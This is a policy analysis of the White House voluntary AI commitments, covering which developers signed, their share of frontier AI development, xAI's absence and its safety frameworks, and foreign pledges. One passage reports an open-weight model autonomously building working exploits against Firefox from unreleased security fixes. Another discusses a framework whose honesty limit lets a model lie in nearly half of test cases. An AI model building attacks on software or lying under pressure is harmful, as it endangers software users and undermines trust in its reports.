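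Accounts of Google's role vary. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes all five models as distilled from unspecified Gemini models, meaning they learned by imitating the output of Google's models. Android Central's *Siri's biggest upgrade in years comes with help from Gemini* says that Apple trained the models and then refined them with Gemini technology. According to AI Central, the hardest requests go to a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters, a figure from a Bloomberg report that neither company has confirmed. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, has stressed that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google offers its own customers, but that does not rule out a custom one.

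The collaboration probably removes one of Apple's excuses. The September 2023 scope clause compares a model with the company's own previous best. If Apple accepted that clause, it almost certainly covers the new models, which Apple called a "huge upgrade". Apple would then have to red-team them for the listed dangers and publish the kind of reports it largely failed to publish in 2024. The July 2023 clause would still exempt them unless they led the industry. Apple could also argue that it did not "produce" a model built largely from Google's technology, though that would be awkward while it sells the models under its own name.

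Google is a signatory too, so both partners have promised to test their models. But Google's tests of Gemini do not necessarily show how safe Apple's versions are. A distilled model may lose some of the original's safeguards, and Apple connects its models to people's messages, photos and apps. Each company could reasonably assume that the other had done some of the testing. The commitments do not address one company adapting another's model, because the White House wrote them as each company's promises about its own models.

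The arrangement also affects Apple's promise to protect its model weights. iGeeksBlog's *Apple foundation models explained* reports that Apple's largest model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. It is the first of Apple's foundation models to run outside Apple's own infrastructure. Apple says it worked with Google to extend Private Cloud Compute there with the same security guarantees. But Private Cloud Compute protects users' data, and Wang and colleagues refused to count it as protection for model weights in 2024. Protecting the weights of Apple's most powerful model from hackers and insiders now depends partly on Google's staff and security, and Google passed only one of the study's three indicators for that promise.

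## How much of advanced AI development did the sixteen signatories account for?

The signatories made every model that held the overall capability record between March 2023 and November 2026, but none of the five strongest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) of June 2026. Their coverage, meaning their share of AI development, depends on whether one counts records, models, developers, computing power or users.

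Most of the data comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and the computing power behind them. Epoch does not sort developers by whether they signed, so the shares in this table were calculated from its figures.

| What counts | Date | Signatories' share | Largest outside the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models that set a capability record | March 2023 to August 2026 | 18 of 18 | None |
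| The 20 highest-scoring models | September 2026 | 16 of 20 | Moonshot (China) |
| The 10 developers with the best models | September 2026 | 4 of 10 | Moonshot |
| Models trained at the scale of GPT-4 | June 2025 | 24 of 33 | xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, two each |
| Estimated computing power behind those models | June 2025 | At least half | xAI |
| Computing power used by five leading labs | December 2025 | About 90% | xAI |
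| The 5 strongest open-weight models | June 2026 | 0 of 5 | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) |
| Users of consumer products | 2026 | Unknown, probably high | Unknown |

### Capability records

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI chose the scale arbitrarily, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete.

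Eighteen models held the record from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of August 2026. OpenAI made thirteen of them, Anthropic three and Google two. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later raised the record to 169, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on November 9, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Fable 5.2 also passed a Google model to top a separate index from the company Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

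The record changed hands often, so outsiders had plenty of chances to take it. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports a median stay at the top of about seven weeks since early 2024. The signatories' perfect count includes at least one near tie. An outsider probably came closest in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 scored 146.9 against a record of 147.5, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Another Epoch AI table gives Grok 4 the same score as OpenAI's o3, which had held the record that spring.

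The signatories' share falls when the count extends beyond the top-scoring model. In Epoch's September 2026 data, four of the twenty highest-scoring models came from non-signatories: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. When developers are ranked by their best model, only four of the top ten are signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta). The other six are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and xAI and Thinking Machines from the United States.

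Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, five points below the record at the time but higher than any model had scored before March. By this measure, the Chinese company was a little over four months behind the leaders and slightly ahead of Google's and Meta's best models in the same data. The true gap may be wider. Epoch cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, and Moonshot has published the weights of several earlier Kimi models.

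On the stricter reading of the July 2023 scope clause, the five model-specific promises cover roughly the models that set a record. Epoch's data includes about 110 models that the seven first-wave companies released between signing and the end of August 2026, counting updated versions separately. Only 17 of them set a record. On that reading, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could hold every record even if the five promises didn't cover most of their models.

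### Training runs and total computing power

Another way to measure coverage is by the computation used to train each model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In June 2025, Epoch AI published a list of 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about half its estimate for GPT-4. Signatories made 24 of them, or 73%: OpenAI eight, Google six, Anthropic five, Meta and Inflection two each, and Nvidia one. The other nine came from xAI, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, with two each, and from ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco, with one each.

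Several of these models are borderline. Many developers don't publish training details, so Epoch estimated some models' computing power from their benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models with known figures, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much computing power as GPT-4, which would put it just below the threshold, but Epoch included it partly because it assumed the model took at least as much as its weaker predecessor. Four of the nine outside models are within 20% of the threshold, and Epoch named another 22 models that it could not confidently rule out. Adding or removing a few models would change the share by several percentage points but not the general picture.

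A bigger problem is that counting models gives one that barely passes the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP the same weight as xAI's Grok-3, which used 46 times that much (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP). Epoch has estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33 models, and signatories account for almost exactly half of the total. Grok-3 alone accounts for about three-quarters of the other half. The signatories' actual share is higher, because the eight models without estimates all belong to OpenAI or Google, which both signed. Even at the minimum of 10²⁵ FLOP each, those eight would raise the share to 53%, and several were probably much larger.

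In 2025 the largest training runs with published estimates were xAI's. Epoch AI put Grok 4, released that July, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5, though it labels both figures speculative. A year later Epoch still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run. But its 2026 table has no training estimates for most of the leading American models released that year, so OpenAI or Anthropic may well have passed xAI since.

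Training compute also understates how capable some non-signatories' models are. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just short of the threshold that GPT-5 passes. Yet DeepSeek's model scores 149 on the capabilities index, against GPT-5's 150.

The signatories' share is much higher for total computing power, which covers research and serving customers as well as training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading labs used in December 2025, converted into the equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

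| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | Signatory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Yes |
| Meta's AI lab | 996,000 | Yes |
| xAI (listed as SpaceXAI) | 615,000 | No |

The four signatories account for about 90% of this total. The estimates for Google and Meta are rough because outsiders can't easily tell how each company divides its chips between its lab and its other businesses, but xAI's share is small throughout the ranges Epoch gives.

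The 90% figure is a share of five labs' total, though, not the world's. It leaves out every Chinese developer, although Bogaart and colleagues report that only about 10% of global AI computing power has gone to China since 2022, against 72% to the United States. It also leaves out banks, cloud customers and everyone else who runs AI. According to the headline of a May 2026 newsletter by Josh You, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, frontier labs do not use most AI compute yet.

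Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes just over half of known large-scale models to developers in the United States and a quarter to China, whose share was growing. Even if every American developer had signed, nearly half of those models would have come from other countries, which had only two signatories, Cohere and Stability AI.

### Open-weight models and consumer products

Signatories once led in open-weight models too. When the first seven companies signed in July 2023, the highest-scoring open-weight models were Meta's Llama 2 and Stability AI's adaptation of it. The best one from a developer that never signed, Falcon-40B from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, was about ten points behind Llama 2 on Epoch's index. Meta was ahead again a year later with Llama 3.1, which it released three days before the White House announced Apple's signature.

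That December the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored above every open-weight model from a signatory. No signatory has retaken the lead in Epoch's data since. In June 2026 the five highest-scoring open-weight models in that data were Z.ai's GLM-5.2, three versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with scores between 148 and 152. The highest-scoring from signatories were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 143, Google's Gemma 4 at 142 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 141.

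The signatories could still build strong models. OpenAI's best model in June 2026 scored nearly 162, but it was available only through OpenAI's own service. In effect, the leading American companies stopped competing for the top open-weight position with their best models. The list therefore has very little influence over open-weight models, which are the hardest to control after release because the developer can't withdraw them or cut off a user who misuses them.

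The signatories' share of consumer AI use is probably much higher, but it can't be calculated reliably. There is no good total to divide by, and adding up the companies' user counts would count many people more than once because they use several products. Epoch puts OpenAI's users at around one billion worldwide. Apple, Google and Meta also signed. Apple and Google make the software on nearly all smartphones, and Meta owns several of the largest messaging and social apps. Most people using AI outside China very likely use a signatory's product.

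### American developers missing from the list

The White House never announced several well-known American companies as signatories, although they already existed when the first group signed in July 2023. Most had an obvious counterpart among the companies that signed.

| Company | What it does | Position in July 2023 | Comparable signatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Builds the Grok models | A few months old, with no public model | OpenAI, Anthropic |
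| Databricks | Sells data software and language models to businesses | Had released Dolly 2.0 in April and was buying MosaicML, which had released MPT-7B in May | Cohere, IBM |
| Midjourney | Runs an image generator | Open to the public since 2022 | Adobe, Stability AI |
| Character.AI | Runs chatbots that play characters | Open to the public since 2022 | Inflection |
| Cerebras | Designs AI chips | Had released its own language models in March | Nvidia |
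| ServiceNow | Sells business software | Long established; co-developed the StarCoder 2 coding models in early 2024 | Salesforce |
| Oracle and CoreWeave | Rent out computing power, including to leading labs | Both in business | Amazon, Microsoft |
| Hugging Face | Hosts open-weight models for download | In business since 2016 | None |

The list of signatories does not separate strong developers from weak ones. MosaicML never signed, but its MPT-30B, released a month before the first signing, scored 100 on Epoch's index. Salesforce signed in September, and its XGen-7B, released five days after MPT-30B, scored about 93. These early scores are very uncertain, so MosaicML's lead may not be real, but it clearly wasn't far behind Salesforce.

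Some absences matter more for particular promises. Midjourney makes the kind of content the watermarking promise covers, and two of its competitors signed. Character.AI's chatbots raise child-protection questions that the seventh promise mentions only in passing. Hugging Face differs because the White House wrote the promises for companies that build AI, and none of the eight covers a site that distributes other companies' models.

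Most of these absences have no documented reason. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* found only that nobody had publicly identified xAI as a signatory. It was unclear whether the White House had asked the company to sign. All the companies in the table existed by the time Apple signed, so the administration could have added them during the full year after the first wave.

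Other American labs were founded too late for some or all of the waves. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, was about a month old when Apple signed. OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati started Thinking Machines in 2025, and it never had a chance to sign because the White House added no company after Apple. The lab's first models appeared in Epoch's data in July 2026, and the better one scored 150, the same as GPT-5 had eleven months earlier.

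### Signatories that train few large models

Conversely, ten of the sixteen signatories have no model among the 33 that Epoch listed at GPT-4 scale: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Seven signatories have no model in Epoch's September 2026 index data, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. Inflection is one of the seven, even though it trained two of the models on the GPT-4-scale list.

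A very large technology company can lag well behind in building AI models. Amazon, one of the largest in the world, signed in the first wave, but its Nova Pro model scored about 124 in December 2024, lower than GPT-4 had scored 21 months earlier.

Amazon and Microsoft also matter to advanced AI as cloud providers. According to Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. As with Apple's largest model in Google's data centers, keeping a promise to protect the weights then depends partly on the provider. Microsoft, Amazon and Google signed the commitments, but Oracle and CoreWeave did not. Neither did SpaceX, which rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A signatory's most valuable model can therefore be in the data center of a company that did not sign.

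Wang and colleagues recommend writing commitments for each layer of the supply chain and naming the companies in it. A cloud provider would promise to secure the machines, a data supplier such as Scale AI would make promises about data, and only developers would promise to test models. The White House did not divide the promises this way, so the sixteen signatures appear to cover more of model development than they do.

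### One model outside the list

The signatories' share is a good measure for harms that grow with use. If an AI system gives biased answers or invents news headlines, the damage depends roughly on how many people rely on it. If the companies that serve most users behaved better, they would prevent most of the harm, even if a few small developers did nothing.

Deliberate misuse works differently, because the person chooses which model to use. Someone who wants help breaking into computers will look for the least protected model that can do the job. If nine out of ten capable models refuse, the tenth is still available, so 90% coverage may give far less than 90% of the protection.

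Bogaart and colleagues describe Epoch's recent test of one such model, the open-weight GLM 5.3. It belongs to a series made by Z.ai, which never signed the commitments. In an offline test environment, the model analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. Without human input, it built attacks that worked against six recent versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Google's Chrome, though they thought better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

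Epoch argues that this kind of attack used to require either a lot of time and expertise or special access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI has limited its specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers, PYMNTS reports. But anyone can download the weights of GLM 5.3.

The promise on model weights covers only theft and leaks, so Z.ai could have signed the commitments and still published the model. If the scope clause covered the model, Z.ai would have had to test it for hacking abilities and report on what it could do. Those steps might have warned browser makers earlier, but they would not have stopped anyone from downloading the model.

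The lag between signatories and outsiders roughly shows how much restraint by the signatories alone could achieve. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June 2026, scored 152 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the first model from a signatory to pass that level, in November 2025, so open-weight models were about seven months behind. The index measures general capability, so the lag for a particular dangerous ability could be shorter or longer. But if the leading signatories held such an ability back, software makers and governments would probably have only months to prepare before a company outside the list released it.

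## Why is xAI missing from the list?

Neither the Biden White House nor xAI seems to have explained publicly why the company did not sign. Musk announced xAI on July 12, 2023, nine days before the White House presented the first seven signatories. After the 2024 election, FedScoop could not determine whether the White House had never asked xAI to sign or the company's leaders had declined. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote only that xAI "did not publicly agree" to the commitments. The company may have been too new, the White House may have left it out, perhaps because of its quarrels with Musk, or xAI may have been unwilling to sign. Without direct evidence, the best way to test these explanations is to look at what xAI agreed to when someone else asked.

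### Was xAI too new?

In July 2023 xAI had almost nothing to make commitments about. Musk had founded the company that March, but *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that he had only hinted for months that he wanted to build an alternative to ChatGPT. According to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk's new AI company aims to 'understand the universe'* (2023), the company's website was a single page that introduced the team and invited engineers and researchers to apply. xAI began training its first model, Grok 1, around August. The White House had been talking to the leading developers since at least May, so the timing is enough to explain why xAI wasn't in the first wave.

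xAI's newness also explains its absence from the second wave fairly well, since on September 12, 2023, it had a model in training and nothing on the market. The explanation gets much weaker after November 4, when xAI unveiled its Grok chatbot. Buchanan, the White House adviser, suggested that announcing an AI product made Apple a candidate. By that standard, xAI became a candidate seven months before Apple did. By July 2024, xAI had been training Grok 2 for about five months and had already signed the Seoul commitments.

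However, the White House added only one company after September 2023. Databricks, Midjourney and Character.AI are all older than xAI and are also missing from the list. After the second wave, a company apparently joined only if something specific prompted it, so xAI's absence is less unusual than it looks.

### Musk and the Biden administration

Musk and the administration were on bad terms for most of Biden's presidency. In 2021, Musk complained publicly when Biden hosted an electric car event with Detroit's carmakers but not Tesla. In November 2023, less than two weeks after xAI unveiled Grok, the White House condemned Musk for endorsing an antisemitic post. He endorsed Donald Trump on July 13, 2024, 13 days before the White House announced Apple's signature. A joint announcement would have been awkward for both sides. The dates fit the idea that politics kept xAI off the list, but no official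 or xAI employee appears to have said so.

The same administration did make an agreement with xAI, though. In March 2025, Buchanan said on a podcast that the US AI Safety Institute had a memorandum of understanding with the company. According to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny*, the two sides negotiated and signed it under Biden. The institute's memoranda set up voluntary cooperation on research, testing and evaluation.

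xAI's agreement with the institute rules out a general refusal by either side to deal with the other. Politics could still explain xAI's absence from the White House list, because the institute belonged to the Commerce Department and could work with xAI without a public event. The institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI but never announced the one with xAI. Officials and xAI may both have wanted the testing but not the publicity. The signing date isn't public, so they may instead have signed too late in Biden's term to bother with an announcement.

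It is also unclear what xAI did under the agreement. Axios could not establish whether the institute had tested Grok 3, which xAI had released the month before, while Anthropic had said publicly that the institute tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release. One sign of cooperation came in August 2025, when xAI named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the safety institute's parent agency, among four organizations that had helped it identify the steps towards biological and chemical weapons that its models should not assist. xAI did not mention the memorandum there.

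When Buchanan disclosed the agreement, xAI's founder, Musk, was leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, and the institute's staff were expecting cuts. xAI was therefore a partner of an institute that Musk was in a position to shrink. The institute survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

On May 5, 2026, the government did announce a new agreement between CAISI and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also covers Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so evaluators can see what the models can do. The agreements go further than the White House red-teaming promise, which let companies choose their own outside experts. NIST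 counted more than 40 completed evaluations but did not break them down by developer, so the public can't tell whether any involved Grok.

### Musk's views on regulation

Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, and Nolan notes that Musk has campaigned for stricter regulation throughout. In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

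The clearest test came in August 2024 with California's SB 1047. According to Quartz, the bill would have required safety testing and safeguards from companies that spent more than $100 million developing a model or whose model passed a certain threshold of computing power. Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down immediately, and the state attorney general could have acted against them over severe harm. On August 26, Musk posted that California "should probably pass" the bill, though he called it a tough decision, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI, which had signed the White House commitments in the first wave, came out against the bill the week before, arguing that such rules should be federal, according to Fortune (2024).

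Musk, whose company was not on the list, supported a binding bill that OpenAI, one of the first signatories, opposed. His motives may have been mixed, since he has feuded with OpenAI for years and the bill would have constrained it too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so xAI never had to comply. But Musk could not have counted on the veto, and xAI was spending at the scale the bill targeted.

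xAI signed the voluntary Seoul commitments three months before Musk backed SB 1047, so a preference for binding rules over voluntary pledges doesn't easily explain why the company stayed off the White House list.

On July 31, 2025, xAI announced that it would sign only the safety part of a European Union code on AI, and called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation". If xAI already held this view in 2023, the White House commitments would have been hard to accept, because they combined red-teaming and security with promises on bias, privacy, watermarking and public reporting, and a company could not sign only some of them. If xAI was unwilling to sign, this is the most plausible reason, but it is a guess based on a position the company took two years later.

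### The Seoul promise and the late framework

xAI was one of the sixteen companies that the UK government announced as signing the Seoul commitments on May 21, 2024. Each of them agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, before the next summit in France in early 2025. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds, as the law firm Freshfields summarized the terms.

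xAI produced a document for the deadline but no thresholds. xAI (2025) dated its draft framework February 10, the day the French summit opened. The draft had eleven limits, each a placeholder letter with an example value, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and xAI left the choice of real numbers for a later version. It also limited the framework to models "not currently in development". By the company's own later account, it began training both Grok 3 and Grok 4 around September 2024, so the draft covered neither.

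Some of xAI's example limits were strict. It suggested a maximum score of 65% on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, where GPT-4 had scored 82%, and 15% on a virology test, where the best models had reached 35%. A new Grok could probably have stayed under those limits only if its safeguards made it refuse many of the questions. Keeping the examples in the final version would have been a serious commitment.

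xAI promised an updated version within three months and repeated the promise when xAI (2025) reissued the draft on February 20. The first deadline passed on May 10, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from the watchdog group The Midas Project. The final version appeared on August 20, more than three months late, and xAI has revised it twice since.

| Version | Occasion | Limits on xAI's models |
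| --- | --- | --- |
| February 10, 2025 (draft) | The Seoul deadline | Eleven placeholders, for future models only |
| August 20, 2025 | The final version promised for May | Two: answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test of honesty |
| December 30, 2025 | A California law on frontier AI | The same two |
| June 30, 2026 | The safety chapter of the EU code | No numbers; xAI proceeds only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable |

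Only one of the eleven placeholders clearly survived into the August version of xAI (2025), a lenient limit on the honesty test MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model that lies nearly half the time would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic loss of control it is supposed to guard against. The biology and chemistry limit is more meaningful, because it measures whether the safeguards work on the questions that matter. xAI set no limit for cyberattacks. It relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, reasoning that outside testers had found them less capable than a human professional.

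xAI also weakened its plans for an emergency. In the draft it "would immediately notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat and would shut down a system whose continued operation made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely. In August it wrote that it "may" do either, and that it would first have to decide whether notifying anyone was warranted.

Other companies also fell short at the Seoul deadline. The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise, and it named Meta and Mistral along with xAI. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, included xAI's draft in its March 2025 list of published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Inflection, which had signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, had published no policy.

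xAI's worst failure on transparency came in July 2025, between the draft and the final framework, when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI did not publish the results. Nolan points out that the Seoul commitments included disclosing what models can do and being open about risk assessments. xAI published its first model card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, along with the August framework. It now claims in xAI's *Trust & Safety* to publish one for every frontier model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The company was therefore late on the Seoul promises but did not abandon them.

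### One chapter of the European code

Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models and involves risk assessments, robustness testing and continuous monitoring, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Commits to EU's AI Act Safety Chapter* (2025). xAI signed only that chapter. Meta, which signed the White House commitments, refused to sign any of the three.

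xAI did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, but it must still comply with the law behind them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists the company separately from the full signatories and notes that it must prove its compliance in those two areas by other means. Still, xAI turned down the transparency chapter in the same month that it released Grok 4 without a report.

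xAI's later frameworks show some influence from the chapter it did sign. The June 2026 version of xAI (2026) takes its four main risk areas from the code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. xAI commits to a full assessment at least once a year and to reporting incidents to the authorities where the law requires it. It will develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks, meaning the potential for large-scale harm, to be acceptable. That is close to what it promised in Seoul two years earlier, though xAI makes the judgment itself and no longer gives the two numerical limits in its sections on risk. It has also dropped the claim that its models are too weak to matter in cyberattacks, and now treats such attacks as a core risk.

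xAI seems to have acted faster to meet legal deadlines than to keep its own promises. It revised its framework two days before California's law took effect in January 2026, replacing its own definition of a catastrophe with the stricter legal one. The August 2025 version had focused on events that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. In December, xAI (2025) adopted the law's figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, with the same financial limit. The June 2026 version came about a month before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, a date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). xAI was more than three months late with the one version that had no legal deadline. Two revisions are not many, and xAI might have improved its framework anyway as its models grew more capable and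 critics kept complaining.

### Does absence mean refusal?

xAI clearly did not refuse all commitments, and it has even signed a voluntary pledge at the White House since. In September 2026 it was one of six companies to join President Trump's accord on AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The change of president may have made the difference, but so may the fact that by then no list of leading American developers could plausibly omit xAI.

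xAI was a new company in 2023, which is enough to explain why it didn't sign that year. The most likely explanation for 2024 is that neither side pushed for a signature, because the list had nearly stopped growing and relations between the White House and Musk were poor. xAI may have refused, most plausibly over the promises on bias, privacy and reporting, but nothing on record shows that the White House ever offered it the chance to sign.

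Signing might not have made much practical difference either. One of the eight promises was public reporting. Under the July 2023 scope clause, xAI could have argued that this promise did not cover Grok 4, because the model fell just short of the record on Epoch's index. Under the September clause, which compares a model with the company's own previous best, xAI would have owed a report. But xAI had already promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments, and it still released Grok 4 without a report.

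## Why are so few foreign developers on the list?

Only two of the sixteen signatories, Cohere and Stability AI, are foreign, most likely because the White House was dealing with American companies and left other governments to deal with theirs. There is no public record of it approaching any other foreign developer, or of one refusing. Foreign companies were willing to sign other pledges. Six that are missing from the White House list signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge that December.

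The two foreign signatories, Cohere and Stability AI, joined in the second wave, after an entirely American first wave. Cohere has its headquarters in Toronto, and Stability AI had its headquarters in London when it signed. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) on Apple's signature obscures this by counting "15 leading U.S. AI companies", and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* wrongly lists Cohere among the European companies.

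### Why Washington dealt mainly with American companies

Staying on friendly terms with the people writing the rules is one good reason to sign for a company that sells to US federal agencies or expects American regulation. When the second wave signed, the White House said that it was preparing an executive order, that it would pursue legislation, and that its budget office would soon release draft guidance on how federal agencies buy and use AI. This reason is much weaker for Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, or for the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body funded by the government of Abu Dhabi. It could also explain why Cohere and Stability AI did sign, since both had customers in the United States.

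This explanation is an inference, but it fits the administration's language. The administration described the chief executives it met in May 2023 as leading "four American companies" and said the legislation it wanted would help America lead in responsible AI.

The administration also consulted twenty other governments directly. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the July 2023 announcement in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, names five in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands), seven in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand), four in the Americas (Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile), two in the Middle East (Israel and the United Arab Emirates) and two in Africa (Kenya and Nigeria). In September the White House presented its commitments as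 a complement to Japan's work on AI in the G7, a British safety summit and India's leadership of an international AI partnership. Under that division of labor, the French and South Korean governments would talk to their own companies.

Part of the reason is that few of the twenty countries had a developer of large general-purpose models in 2023. France's Mistral was only a few months old and released its first model fifteen days after the second wave signed. TII's absence is harder to explain, because when the first seven companies signed, its Falcon-40B was the best open-weight model from any developer that never joined, and the White House was already consulting the Emirati government.

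China was not one of the twenty. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a White House event with Alibaba would have been politically awkward for both sides. Chinese developers also had binding rules at home. Since 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot or image generator has had to register it with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and says the process resembles a licensing regime. Providers must also remove unlawful output, adjust their models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine developers by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale AI risks. These rules mainly cover illegal content and discrimination, so they overlap with only part of what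 the White House asked for.

### The White House promises by another route

The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit that produced the Seoul commitments. Nine of the sixteen first signers had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI and six foreign developers: Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu (now Z.ai), TII and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Cohere, which signed both sets of commitments, brought the number of foreign signers to seven.

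The Seoul commitments include a short version of the White House commitments, though most summaries concentrate on risk thresholds. In the opening section of AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies affirm eight "current best practices" in a single sentence. These are the eight White House promises in their original order, from red-teaming to AI for the world's greatest challenges, and some of the wording is nearly identical.

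The Seoul versions are shorter and sometimes softer. For example, companies only have to "work toward" information sharing, and the promise on societal risks no longer mentions bias or privacy. Still, Mistral, Naver, Samsung, Zhipu, TII and G42 accepted a version of everything on the White House list ten months after the first wave, without dealing with the White House. The content of the promises is therefore unlikely to have kept them off that list. Two months later, the White House reopened its list for Apple but added none of these six companies, though adding them would presumably have taken little negotiation.

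The Seoul text also gave foreign companies a more natural government to answer to. Signatories agree to set their risk thresholds with input from trusted parties, including, where appropriate, their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they are headquartered. They also agree to share with those governments details they can't publish. Mistral would deal with the French government and Zhipu with the Chinese government.

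Local ties don't fully explain which companies signed. Samsung and Naver signed at the AI Seoul Summit, which their own government co-hosted. Stability AI did not, although its own government, the UK, was the other host and the company had already agreed to the eight White House commitments.

Chinese companies are the best evidence of developers being invited to sign AI commitments and mostly not doing so. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit because they considered those companies essential to international AI governance. Only Zhipu signed. Singer, who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, does not name the others or explain why they stayed out, though he thinks it was not necessarily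 for lack of interest.

MLex (2025) reported that two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on February 7, 2025, along with Nvidia and the Californian startup Magic. That brought the total to twenty, including nine foreign companies, three of them Chinese. The timing was probably deliberate, since the next summit opened in Paris three days later.

### The Canadian and G7 codes

Foreign developers also had two earlier codes they could follow. Canada's government launched a voluntary code for generative AI on September 27, 2023, just over two weeks after Cohere signed the White House commitments, and Cohere signed the Canadian code too. Signers agree to red-team their systems and publish information about what the systems can and can't do. The code does not mention model weights or conditions for halting a project.

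The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published its code of conduct on October 30, 2023, the same day that Biden signed his executive order. The code's eleven actions for developers of advanced AI cover most of the White House promises and add others, such as protecting personal data and intellectual property. Under the code, organizations should not develop or deploy systems that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights, but it sets no thresholds for what counts as substantial.

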